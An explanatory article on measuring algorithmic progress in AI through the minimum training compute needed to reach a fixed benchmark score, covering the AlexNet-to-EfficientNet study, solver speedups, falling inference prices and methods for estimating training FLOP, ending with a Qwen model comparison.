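# Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score over time

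## What is held fixed and what is measured

Progress in artificial intelligence comes from more computing power, more and better data, and methods that get more out of both. Computing power is fairly easy to track because chips have specifications and prices, but improvements in methods are harder to measure. One approach is to fix a level of performance on some test and track how the least computation anyone has used to train a system to that level changes over the years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports the best-known result of this kind. It found that training an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, the 2012 network that prompted widespread interest in the field, took 44 times less computation by 2019.

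A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, a computer runs an example through the function, compares the output with the desired answer, calculates which way to shift each parameter to reduce the error, and shifts each one slightly. It repeats this with more examples, millions of times. Nearly all of this work is addition and multiplication, and one such operation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training, which doesn't depend on the speed of the chip. For an image classifier, it equals the FLOP per training image times the number of images times the number of passes through them. A network that needs 3 billion FLOP per image and makes 50 passes through a million images takes 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP to train.

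A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a common score is top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the network's five best guesses include the right label. Hernandez and Brown measured AlexNet's top-5 accuracy as 79.1%.

Researchers usually report progress as a new best score, say a 1% gain in accuracy. This is a poor unit, partly because points of accuracy are not equal. Hernandez and Brown compare a rise from 89% to 94% with one from 94.99% to 99.99%. Both are gains of five points, but the first removes a little under half of the errors and the second removes all but one in five hundred. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, had made a similar argument about machine translation, where a point gained in the 90% range is arguably much more useful than one gained around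 30%.

The larger problem is that a score does not show how much compute was used to reach it. One team may gain 1% by training a bigger network for four times as long, with no new idea, while another may make the same gain with no more compute than last year, and both will report the same score. Points of accuracy, translation quality and chess rating also cannot be converted into one another, whereas a halving of compute can be compared across all these tasks.

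### The minimum and its halving time

Let c_i(s) be the compute-to-target of model i, that is, the FLOP its training has consumed when it first reaches the target score s. A model that never reaches s has no such value and drops out. For a target s and a date t,

C(s,t) = the smallest c_i(s) among all models published by date t.

Suppose that model X, from January 2020, reaches the target after 800 units of compute. Model Y, from January 2021, ends with a much better score, but it is a larger network and needs 1,000 units to reach the target. Model Z, from January 2022, needs 200. Then C(s,t) is 800 through 2020 and 2021 and drops to 200 when Z appears. X and Z are record models. Y does not affect the series, though it may well have been the most discussed model at the time.

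A later date only adds models to the comparison, so C(s,t) can fall or stay level but never rise. A year in which most new models wasted compute would look flat. The minimum also covers only published models. Someone may have kept private a recipe that needed less compute, or nobody may have tuned an efficient network for an old target, so C(s,t) is an upper bound on the compute that was necessary. C(s,t) is undefined until some model reaches s, so it leaves out the progress that made the first success possible.

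The efficiency factor R between two dates is the earlier minimum divided by the later one. It contains log2(R) halvings. If T months lie between the dates, then

halving time = T / log2(R)

annual factor = 2^(12 / halving time) = R^(12/T).

In the example, R is 4 and T is 24 months, so the halving time is 12 months and the annual factor is 2. For AlexNet's level, R is 44 and T is seven years, or 84 months. Since log2(44) is about 5.46, the halving time is 84 / 5.46, or about 15.4 months, and the annual factor is 2^(12/15.4), or about 1.7. Hernandez and Brown give the figure as 16 months and call it the doubling time of efficiency, which is equivalent to the halving time of compute.

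An annual factor of 1.7 is also a fall of about 42% a year. Such percentages are best converted to factors before comparison, because a 90% fall is a tenfold reduction and an 80% fall is a fivefold one, a difference that looks small in percentages. The formulas also use only the two end points. In the example they give a steady halving every year, although the compute needed stayed the same for two years and then fell all at once.

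### The same problems, old programs and new

Computer scientists have long judged algorithms by the work they need for a given result. For sorting a list, they can calculate this mathematically. The number of steps grows on average like n log n for quicksort, where n is the length of the list, and like n² for many simpler methods. Sorting a million items therefore takes roughly 20 million steps with quicksort and a trillion with the simpler methods. Hernandez and Brown consider such an analysis impractical for neural networks, because their answers are approximate and their tasks have no clear scale of difficulty. Researchers can instead give old and new methods the same task and compare how much compute each uses.

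The clearest precedent comes from mixed-integer programming, which means finding the best value of some quantity, such as cost, under linear constraints when some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. An early example is deciding which coal mines to close, since each mine is either open or shut. Companies have sold programs for solving these problems for decades, and the old versions still run.

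In late 2007, Bixby ran twelve successive versions of the CPLEX solver on the same 1,892 problems from industry and academia, using identical machines. He describes the test in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012). For each pair of neighbouring versions, he computed the ratio of solving times on every problem that at least one of the two had solved, then took the geometric mean of the ratios, an average in which a tenfold speed-up and a tenfold slow-down cancel out. The product of these averages was a speed-up of more than 29,000 times. Gurobi, a newer solver that began at about the level of the last CPLEX version in the test, became a further 16.2 times faster by 2012. The combined speed-up is about 470,000 times, or nearly nineteen doublings in 21 years, which Hernandez and Brown state as a doubling every 13 months. They estimate that Moore's law,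 the long-run improvement in chips, gave a speed-up of about 1,500 times over the same period.

Bixby stopped every run after 30,000 seconds and recorded that time for any problem the solver had not finished. This makes the old programs look faster than they were. If an early version would have needed 3 million seconds and a later one needs 30, the true speed-up is 100,000-fold, but the recorded one is 1,000-fold. Hernandez and Brown therefore consider the estimate conservative in this respect, though they add that Bixby ran Gurobi and had a reason to want large speed-ups. Measuring the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance requires no such cut-off, because the measurement starts from a model that has already reached the target.

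The largest step in Bixby's chain, a factor of more than ten, came with one CPLEX release in 1998. Its developers had systematically gone through about thirty years of published theory, almost none of which was used in commercial solvers, and implemented as much of it as they could. So both this series and C(s,t) reflect when good ideas get into working programs, which can be decades after someone has them.

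These trends can also stop. For plain linear programming, without the whole-number condition, Bixby reports that algorithms improved by a factor of about 3,300 between 1988 and 2004, doubling roughly every 16 months, while machines became 1,600 times faster. After 2004 he saw essentially no further improvement in the standard algorithms. A later comparison, *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020*, credits algorithms with a factor of about nine for linear problems and around 50 for mixed-integer ones, while hardware became about 20 times faster. A factor of 50 in nineteen years is a doubling every 40 months, compared with Bixby's 13 months. Removing the 1998 jump, which lies outside the later study's window, would only lengthen Bixby's figure to about 16 months. Either progress slowed or the choice and handling of test problems affects the result a great deal. Koch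 (2022), presenting the later study in a talk, stressed that its averages vary widely and considerably understate the algorithmic gains, since the new programs solve in seconds many problems that the old ones cannot solve in any reasonable time. Without a solving time for the old programs, the speedup on those problems cannot be calculated.

Grace's survey, which she wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked for similar trends more widely.

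| Domain | Improvement that Grace found | Part played by algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (can any choice of true and false values satisfy a logical formula?) | 5–15% a year in recent solver competitions | Competition results show solver progress |
| Chess and Go | About 50 rating points a year in chess, about one stone a year in Go | About half, from noisy data |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grows by about 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
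| Physics simulation | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Operations research | Some mixed-integer solvers double in speed each year | All of it, on fixed hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

Grace estimated that, overall, algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware. Her entries are not equally reliable. For the solvers one can hold the problem fixed and measure time, but for chess she had to estimate how many rating points faster hardware adds and credit programmers with the rest, so any error in the hardware estimate carries over into the result. She also advised readers to treat many of the rates as optimistic, because people tend to write about problems where progress has been fast. Her satisfiability data support this, since surveys that chose their problems after the fact showed markedly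 faster progress than the competitions did. The same caution applies to AlexNet's level on ImageNet, which is also a target chosen after the fact, on a task famous for its progress.

### Scores, chips and running costs

A better method also raises the score that can be reached with a fixed amount of compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls this the performance effect, and calls the fall in the investment needed for a given performance the access effect. Both effects are visible on a graph with compute on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis. A more efficient method shifts the curve left, which also makes it higher at any given amount of compute.

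The two effects can differ greatly in size, though. Suppose that ten times more compute adds six points in the middle of a benchmark's range and one point near the top. A method that cuts the compute requirement tenfold then adds six points to a mid-range model's score and one point to a top model's. Measured in compute, the improvement is the same for both models. That holds only if the new curve of score against compute runs parallel to the old one, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, points out in its newsletter that the curves may not be parallel. Some methods save a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones.

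Hardware improvement does not affect C(s,t), which counts operations regardless of what they cost. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures this improvement as the calculations per second that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys in a GPU, the type of chip on which most AI training runs. Epoch AI separately estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grows about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Gains from better methods and better hardware multiply. If methods cut the FLOP requirement by 1.7 times a year while a dollar bought 1.49 times as many FLOP, the cost of reaching the target would fall about 2.5 times a year.

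The dollar cost of reaching a score can fall much faster than the compute required. Hernandez and Brown cite a public contest, DawnBench, in which the cost of training a network to an ImageNet target of 92.9% fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, within a year. By their count, the FLOP needed to reach that target fell tenfold over about four years. The dollar cost also reflects cheaper cloud computing and how busy engineers keep the chips, which evidently mattered a good deal in the contest.

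A falling training requirement is most easily confused with a fall in the price of running a finished model. A model is trained once, but running it costs money every time a user asks a question. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold each year, or about 47% a quarter. In its main example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

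A thirteenfold fall in price each year is a halving every 3.2 months. The training compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 15.4 months, but the difference does not mean that methods improved five times as fast, because the price also reflects chips and profit margins. Roodman and Bye find that the price falls by 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new and by 32% a quarter two years later, and they suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors arrive. Training compute and running cost can even move in opposite directions, since a developer can train a small network for unusually long to get a model that is cheap to run.

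The measured fall in price also depends on which prices a study tracks. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from more than 21,000 posted prices, adjusted for model quality, and found a fall of 0.73 log points a year over 2025 to 2026, a factor of about two. This probably explains part of the difference from Roodman and Bye's factor of thirteen, since they track the cheapest offer at each score, a minimum like C(s,t), while Zhu estimates how prices moved across the market at constant quality. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length before answering use more text per task, and the amount of text grew faster than its price fell.

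## The ImageNet study of 2020: AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute

Hernandez and Brown published their study in May 2020, when both worked at OpenAI. To compare many networks on roughly equal terms, they retrained each one and checked how long it took to match AlexNet's accuracy.

The target of 79.1% top-5 accuracy comes from a later re-implementation of AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown list a higher figure, 83.0%, for the original AlexNet paper. Different test methods may explain part of the gap. Hernandez and Brown always scored a network on one crop from the centre of each picture, whereas some papers combined a network's predictions over many crops, which improves accuracy. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, cut their network's top-5 error from 7.8% to 5.8% by using 144 crops instead of one. Hernandez and Brown could not say which kind of test produced AlexNet's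 83.0%. They tested every network they trained in the same way, so the comparison is fair in this respect, but "AlexNet's level" refers to the accuracy of the re-implementation.

### Retraining the networks

Most of the networks came from the examples supplied with PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. The MobileNets and ShuffleNets, two families of small networks, came from other open-source implementations. Hernandez and Brown trained each network for up to 90 epochs (passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images), in batches of 256. They used the same training algorithm throughout and changed little except the learning rate, which sets how far each step shifts the parameters. The rate started at 0.01 for two older designs and at 0.1 for later ones. They tried other starting rates and rates of decay on one network, ResNet-18, and the suggested values did best. AlexNet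 kept its original schedule, in which the learning rate drops tenfold every 30 epochs. The later networks got a smoother schedule, which often raised their measured efficiency considerably.

Uniform settings make network designs easier to compare, but they leave out better ways of training a given network, which are also algorithmic progress. The study therefore mostly measures progress in architecture, the arrangement of a network's layers and connections.

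EfficientNet-b0, the network that produced the factor of 44, is the exception because Hernandez and Brown did not retrain it. Its developers sent them points from its learning curve, which tracks accuracy during training, and ran an extra experiment with a shorter warm-up period. In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) had trained it with a different optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes), automatically chosen distortions of the training images, and random skipping of layers. The last record therefore combines a new architecture with a new training recipe, while the recipes behind the earlier records were much more similar to one another.

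The quality of the copies also varied. The copy of ShuffleNet v1 ended at 64.6% top-1 accuracy (the share of pictures for which the single best guess is right), compared with 67.6% in the original paper. A less accurate copy may well also take longer to reach the target, so the study probably overstates ShuffleNet's compute. This does not affect the factor of 44, which depends on AlexNet's compute but not ShuffleNet's. Hernandez and Brown believe that their copy of AlexNet had better initial parameter values than the original. If so, the original needed more compute than they recorded, and 44 is too low.

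### Working out the 44

The compute-to-target of each network is a product:

compute-to-target = 3 × operations per image × images per epoch × epochs needed.

The operations per image are those of a forward pass, in which the network turns an image into a guess. The backward pass, which works out how to shift each parameter, takes about twice as many, so the two together take three times the forward pass. For AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0 this gives

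AlexNet: 3 × 0.77 × 10^9 × 1.28 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 2.66 × 10^17

EfficientNet-b0: 3 × 0.39 × 10^9 × 1.28 × 10^6 × 4 ≈ 6.0 × 10^15.

Reaching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute after seven years. Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, would have improved hardware about 11-fold over the same period.

Researchers often state such totals in teraflop/s-days. One teraflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a trillion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^16 operations. AlexNet's run comes to 3.1 of these and EfficientNet-b0's to 0.069. The paper's table of results lists 266.1 "teraflop/s-days" for AlexNet and 6.0 for EfficientNet-b0, but those numbers are actually in units of 10^15 operations, so reading them as labeled overstates the compute 86-fold. The formula under the table also omits the factor of three, although every row includes it. OpenAI's *Algorithmic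 Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public repository that accompanied the study ("SOTA" stands for state of the art), has the correct values.

Hernandez and Brown counted operations with a program by the GitHub user Lyken17, which returns multiply-accumulates. Each is a multiplication followed by an addition, or two FLOP if the two are counted separately. Counted that way, AlexNet's run took about 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP and EfficientNet-b0's about 1.2 × 10^16. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* also counts them separately and gives 4.7 × 10^17 for AlexNet, from slightly different inputs. The ratio of 44 holds as long as both networks are measured in the same unit, and they appear to be. The list containing Tan and Le's figure for EfficientNet-b0 gives 4.1 billion operations per image for ResNet-50, close to the 3.86 billion that Hernandez and Brown got from the counting program.

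Operation counts also don't measure how efficiently a chip performs the operations. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *ShuffleNet*, compared a version of their network with AlexNet on a phone processor. Based on the operation count, it should have run 18 times faster, but it ran 13 times faster. They were testing the speed of a trained network, but savings in training compute and training time can differ in the same way.

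### Six records among sixteen networks

Hernandez and Brown measured sixteen networks, six of which held the record for least compute at some point.

| Record model | Date | Billion operations per image | Epochs needed | Total (10^15 operations) | Efficiency factor | From fewer epochs | From cheaper epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 0.77 | 90 | 266.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
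| GoogLeNet | Sept 2014 | 2.00 | 8 | 61.4 | 4.3 | 11 | 0.38 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 0.57 | 11 | 24.0 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 0.14 | 24 | 12.9 | 21 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.14 | 20 | 10.8 | 25 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 0.39 | 4 | 6.0 | 44 | 22 | 2.0 |

The last two columns multiply to the efficiency factor, apart from rounding. GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet but less compute in total, because it needed only 8 epochs. ShuffleNet v1 used far fewer operations per image but needed 24 epochs. EfficientNet-b0 used 2.8 times as many operations per image as ShuffleNet v2 but a fifth as many epochs. Because the target is AlexNet's own final accuracy, AlexNet's compute includes all 90 of its epochs, which makes the gains from fewer epochs look larger than they otherwise would.

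Compute per image is therefore a poor guide to total training compute. SqueezeNet, another small network, needed 0.36 billion operations per image, slightly fewer than EfficientNet-b0, but it took 53 epochs to reach the target and so used twelve times as much compute in total.

Newer networks often needed more compute than older ones. VGG-11, from 2014, needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, and Wide ResNet-50, from 2016, needed 16% more. Wide ResNet-50 got there in just 7 epochs, but it used 11.5 billion operations per image. VGG-11 ended at 86.8% top-5 accuracy, far above AlexNet, though it used more compute than AlexNet at every level of accuracy on the way up. After GoogLeNet, 31 months passed without a new record for the least compute. The study includes several well-known networks from that period, among them ResNet-50, which needed almost twice as much compute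 as GoogLeNet.

The study's long period without a new record probably reflects the sizes of network that people chose to publish as much as any lack of ideas. Many of these networks were larger than they needed to be to match AlexNet's accuracy. Hernandez and Brown reduced ResNet-50's layers by a factor of 1.4, its width by 1.2 and its image resolution by 1.3, and the smaller network reached AlexNet's level with 2.1 times less compute than the full-size version. That would be about 56 × 10^15 operations, slightly below GoogLeNet's 61.4 × 10^15, so a smaller ResNet could have set a record well before MobileNet did if someone had trained one for this purpose.

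The same consideration helps explain who did set the records. Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *MobileNets*, wanted networks that would respond quickly on phones and other small devices. Zhang and colleagues had the same goal and worked with budgets of roughly 10 to 150 million operations per image. Both groups built small networks to reduce the compute needed to run them, not to train them, and a small network is enough to reach a target as low as AlexNet's accuracy.

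Hernandez and Brown made similar estimates for other tasks, though each compares only two systems. Besides the tenfold fall in compute for the 92.9% ImageNet target, they found reductions by factors of 9 and 61 for translation. They estimated that DeepMind's AlphaZero matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero at the board game Go with 8 times less compute about a year later. AlphaZero's whole training run took 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's, and it reached the same level after 390,000 of its 700,000 steps, so the factor is 4.4 × 700,000/390,000, or about 7.9. For the video game Dota 2, OpenAI retrained its system from scratch and reached the old level of skill with 5 times less compute. The original system had trained for ten months while the game's makers changed the rules about every two weeks, and it used some of its compute to adapt to the changes. Hernandez and Brown treat the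 Go and Dota results separately from the ImageNet trend because each was mainly the work of one research group over a short period.

### Which ideas made the difference

Hernandez and Brown credit the factor of 44 to five ideas: batch normalisation, residual connections, sparsity, appropriate scaling and architecture search. A thorough study would have removed each feature from the successful networks in turn, with network size held constant, and measured how much performance fell. They say they ran a few such tests but relied mainly on less direct evidence, including what each network's inventors had credited. They note that inventors have a reason to emphasise what is new.

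Batch normalisation shows how uncertain the resulting numbers are. The technique rescales the values inside a network, for each batch of training images, to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then lets the network learn a suitable scale and offset. This keeps training stable at higher learning rates. Hernandez and Brown cite a 14-fold reduction in the compute needed to match Inception, a relative of GoogLeNet. In Ioffe and Szegedy's experiments, Inception took 31 million training steps to reach its best accuracy, and adding batch normalisation alone reduced this to 13.3 million, a factor of 2.3. The 14-fold figure comes from a version that needed 2.1 million steps, but for that version they had also raised the learning rate fivefold, removed dropout (the random switching-off of parts of a network during training), shuffled the images more thoroughly and made several other changes. Some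 of the extra reduction is still due to batch normalisation, because the original network failed to train at the higher learning rate, so a fair figure lies somewhere between 2.3 and 14. Hernandez and Brown also tried to measure the effect by training a ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, but got no figure because the network did not learn.

Hernandez and Brown don't give a number for residual connections either; they note only that ShuffleNet and EfficientNet contain them. A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, which makes deep networks easier to train.

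The evidence on sparsity is better, though it concerns a slightly different quantity. A layer of an image network holds many channels, each a map of where some feature appears in the picture. An ordinary convolution with a 3 × 3 window mixes all M input channels into each of N output channels, which takes 9MN multiply-adds at every point. MobileNet instead filters each channel separately, for 9M, and then mixes the channels point by point, for MN. The cost relative to the ordinary convolution is

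(9M + MN) / 9MN = 1/N + 1/9.

With 512 channels going in and out, one layer drops from 462 million multiply-adds to about 52 million. Howard and colleagues then built the whole network both ways. The ordinary version needed 4,866 million multiply-adds per image and scored 71.7% top-1, and the sparse version needed 569 million and scored 70.6%. The change cut computation by a factor of 8.6 and lowered accuracy by about one point.

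ShuffleNet goes further by splitting the channels into groups, mixing only within each group, and shuffling the channels between layers so that information can spread. At about 140 million operations per image, Zhang and colleagues found a top-1 error of 33.6% without groups and 32.4% with eight groups. Without the shuffle, the eight-group network's error was 37.6%. These are controlled tests, but they compare fully trained networks at a given amount of compute per image. They do not show how sparsity changes the number of epochs needed to reach 79.1%.

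Hernandez and Brown nonetheless credit sparsity with a factor of at least 4.3 in ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold efficiency gain, because GoogLeNet's designers had named sparsity as their main inspiration and GoogLeNet was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet. They attribute the remaining factor of 5.8 to batch normalisation and residual connections. This inference is weak because the savings that Howard and colleagues measured were in operations per image, whereas GoogLeNet performed more operations per image than AlexNet and gained only by needing fewer epochs. The original AlexNet also already split some of its channels into groups to fit on two chips.

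The shrunken ResNet-50 directly supports scaling as an explanation. Hernandez and Brown also cite Tan and Le's method of enlarging a network's depth, width and resolution together, which they think can reduce compute by a factor of five or more compared with cruder ways of enlarging it. But this method cannot explain the last record, set by EfficientNet-b0, because that is the small network Tan and Le started with before applying the method.

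In architecture search, a program tries many designs and keeps the best. Tan and Le's search maximised accuracy × (operations / 400 million)^(−0.07), so a design with twice the operations had to be about 5% more accurate, in relative terms, to score as well. Hernandez and Brown link the search to EfficientNet-b0's 1.8-fold advantage over ShuffleNet v2. But that advantage comes entirely from needing 4 epochs instead of 20, and the new training recipe could easily account for much of the difference. Tan and Le credit the training settings as well as the architecture and the scaling.

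If the quoted factors for batch normalisation (14), sparsity (4.3), scaling (2.1) and search (1.8) were independent, they would multiply to about 228, even without residual connections. That is about five times the actual improvement of 44. Hernandez and Brown warn that such gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict. The total is much better supported than any division of it among the five ideas.

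### The public tracker

When it announced the study, OpenAI committed to publicly tracking the lowest known compute needed to reach two ImageNet targets and two translation targets. It expected that better results it didn't know of already existed, and invited researchers to submit them with supporting calculations. For the ImageNet targets, researchers could not use outside training data, including other images and human captions, but they could distort the ImageNet images automatically.

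OpenAI created the repository on 13 April 2020 and last changed it on 1 June. A copy from January 2025 contains the same twelve entries as the announcement, and the folder for submitted calculations holds only a placeholder. No one corrected the entry for the higher ImageNet target, which lists 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days and a reduction factor of 10, although 17/0.75 is about 23. The 0.75 probably omits the factor of three for the forward and backward passes. EfficientNet-b1, the network used for that figure, trained for 71 epochs at 0.70 billion operations per image, which comes to 2.2 teraflop/s-days with the factor and 0.74 without it.

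The tracker's lack of records after May 2019 is therefore not evidence that progress on ImageNet stopped then. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated from a statistical model of ImageNet results that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every nine months. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, which includes the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found.

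Others have since continued parts of the tracker's work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* follows how fast compute requirements fall across AI more generally. The nanoGPT speedrun is probably the closest thing to a continually updated version of OpenAI's table. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed score on a set of web text as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the contest has a long history of contributions, and by April 2026 four recent ones were credited to AI agents. The contest measures time instead of operations, so entrants can also improve the record by keeping the chips busier.

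## Reconstructing training compute from published papers

Hernandez and Brown could count operations because they ran most of the training themselves. Studies that include models too expensive to retrain have to rely on what developers publish, and most papers don't state the total training FLOP. In *Estimating Training Compute of Deep Learning Models* (2022), Sevilla and colleagues described two ways to reconstruct it. Erdil and Besiroglu adopted both, and *Estimation*, Epoch AI's current documentation for its database of AI models, describes the same two.

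### Counting operations

The first method needs the network's design and the amount of training data. Each connection in a network multiplies an incoming value by a weight and adds the result to a running sum, so a forward pass takes 2 FLOP per connection. The backward pass takes twice as many because it computes how the error depends on both the weights and the inputs of each layer. As in the ImageNet study, the total is three times the FLOP of a forward pass, multiplied by the number of examples and the number of epochs.

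Language models train on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a type of network that uses each parameter about once per token. The number of connections is then roughly the number of parameters, N, and with D training tokens (counting repeats) the formula becomes

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

This shortcut fails for image networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. A table on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, gives AlexNet 61 million parameters but 0.77 billion multiply-adds per image. Using the parameter count in the shortcut would understate AlexNet's compute nearly 13-fold.

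Epoch AI estimates the training compute of the larger model from *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Adding up the layers gives 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for a forward pass. Training took 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens, so the total is 3 × 3.1 × 10^8 × 7.5 × 10^9, about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut, with all 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10^18. The excess comes mostly from about 62 million parameters in the embedding tables, where the network looks up a list of numbers for each token without doing any arithmetic. Without them, the shortcut gives 6.8 × 10^18.

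In mixture-of-experts models, layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to only a few of them. N must therefore be the number of active parameters, those that a single token uses.

### Working back from the hardware

The second method needs no knowledge of the network:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation.

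Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's example is iGPT-L, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to 2,500 V100 chips running for one day. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilisation, the total is 2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

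Two of these inputs are assumptions. Epoch AI inferred the 16-bit format from the year and the developer, and it chose a typical value for utilisation. It puts the usual range for large training runs at 30–50%. OpenAI assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for ordinary processors in its 2018 analysis, and Erdil and Besiroglu often use 30%. Data on utilisation are scarce. In one analysis, Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models, among which utilisation rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year (90% confidence interval, 1.0 to 1.2). If that trend is real, a researcher who assumes the same utilisation for every year will, after seven years, underestimate the compute of new models relative to old ones by about half.

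Where a paper gives enough detail, the two methods can check each other. OpenAI applied both to several early systems:

| System | Counting operations (10^18 FLOP) | GPU time (10^18 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| VGG (images) | 8.5 | 10 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech recognition) | 26 | 21 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 1,900 | 2,800 |

The results of the two methods agree to within a factor of 1.5, better than the factor of 2 to 3 that OpenAI was aiming for. This slightly overstates the agreement, because OpenAI assumed 50% utilisation for Deep Speech 2. With its usual 33%, the second method would have given only about half as much compute as the first.

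The gap is larger for the transformer. Hernandez and Brown took a figure of 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP for the larger model from the original paper. This is 3.3 times Epoch AI's count, probably because the paper's figure is GPU time multiplied by something close to the chips' peak speed. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, since this avoids guessing the utilisation.

### Confidence grades

Epoch AI gives each database entry one of three grades, each defined by a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means the true value should lie within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. The grade applies to the least certain of the recorded values for compute, parameters and dataset size.

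An estimate is Confident if the developer reported every input, or if the only unknown is utilisation, which seldom changes the result by more than a factor of two. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, is Likely because its developers reported a week of training on one V100 but not the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units. These omissions alone could change the estimate fourfold. The GPT-4 estimate is Speculative because it depends on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

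An efficiency factor is the ratio of two estimates, so it is less certain than either. If the two errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval for the ratio extends by a factor of 4.7 in each direction for two Confident estimates, and by a factor of 26 for two Likely estimates. Errors partly cancel when the models are similar and the researcher treats them the same way, so comparisons within one family of models are usually more reliable.

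### A worked pair: Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B

The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba, which released Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024 and Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months later. Qwen2.5-72B is a dense model, meaning that every token uses all 72 billion parameters. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion tokens of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. This makes

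6 × 72 × 10^9 × 18 × 10^12 ≈ 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 36 trillion tokens and rounds the model's size to 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), which fine-tuned the model, has the more exact figures of 30.5 billion and 3.3 billion. The calculation is

6 × 3.3 × 10^9 × 36 × 10^12 ≈ 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

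Both models then went through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Allowing 10% for this brings the totals to 8.6 × 10^24 and 7.8 × 10^23. That allowance is probably too high for the older model, whose supervised post-training made two passes over about a million examples of at most 32,768 tokens each. That is at most about 66 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the pretraining, not counting reinforcement learning.

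The newer model therefore used about one-eleventh as much compute, despite training on twice as many tokens. Mistakenly counting all 30.5 billion of its parameters would put its pretraining compute at 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP and almost eliminate the difference.

The shortcut also omits part of the attention mechanism, which lets each token draw on earlier ones. The compute for this part depends on the length of the text as well as the number of parameters. Both models were pretrained mostly on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Using Epoch AI's formula for attention layers, and adjusting it because each token attends to half a sequence on average, the omitted part adds about 25% to the newer model's compute but only 4% to the older one's. This lowers the ratio from 11 to about 9, so the shortcut makes models with few active parameters look somewhat more efficient than they are.

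Whether the newer model reached the older one's level depends on which versions one compares. The Qwen3 report gives these scores, in percent:

| Test | Qwen2.5-72B, after post-training | Qwen3-30B-A3B, after post-training | Qwen2.5-72B, base | Qwen3-30B-A3B, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 86.8 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 81.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 49.0 | 65.8 | 45.9 | 43.9 |
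| Mathematics (MATH) | 83.6 | 98.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |

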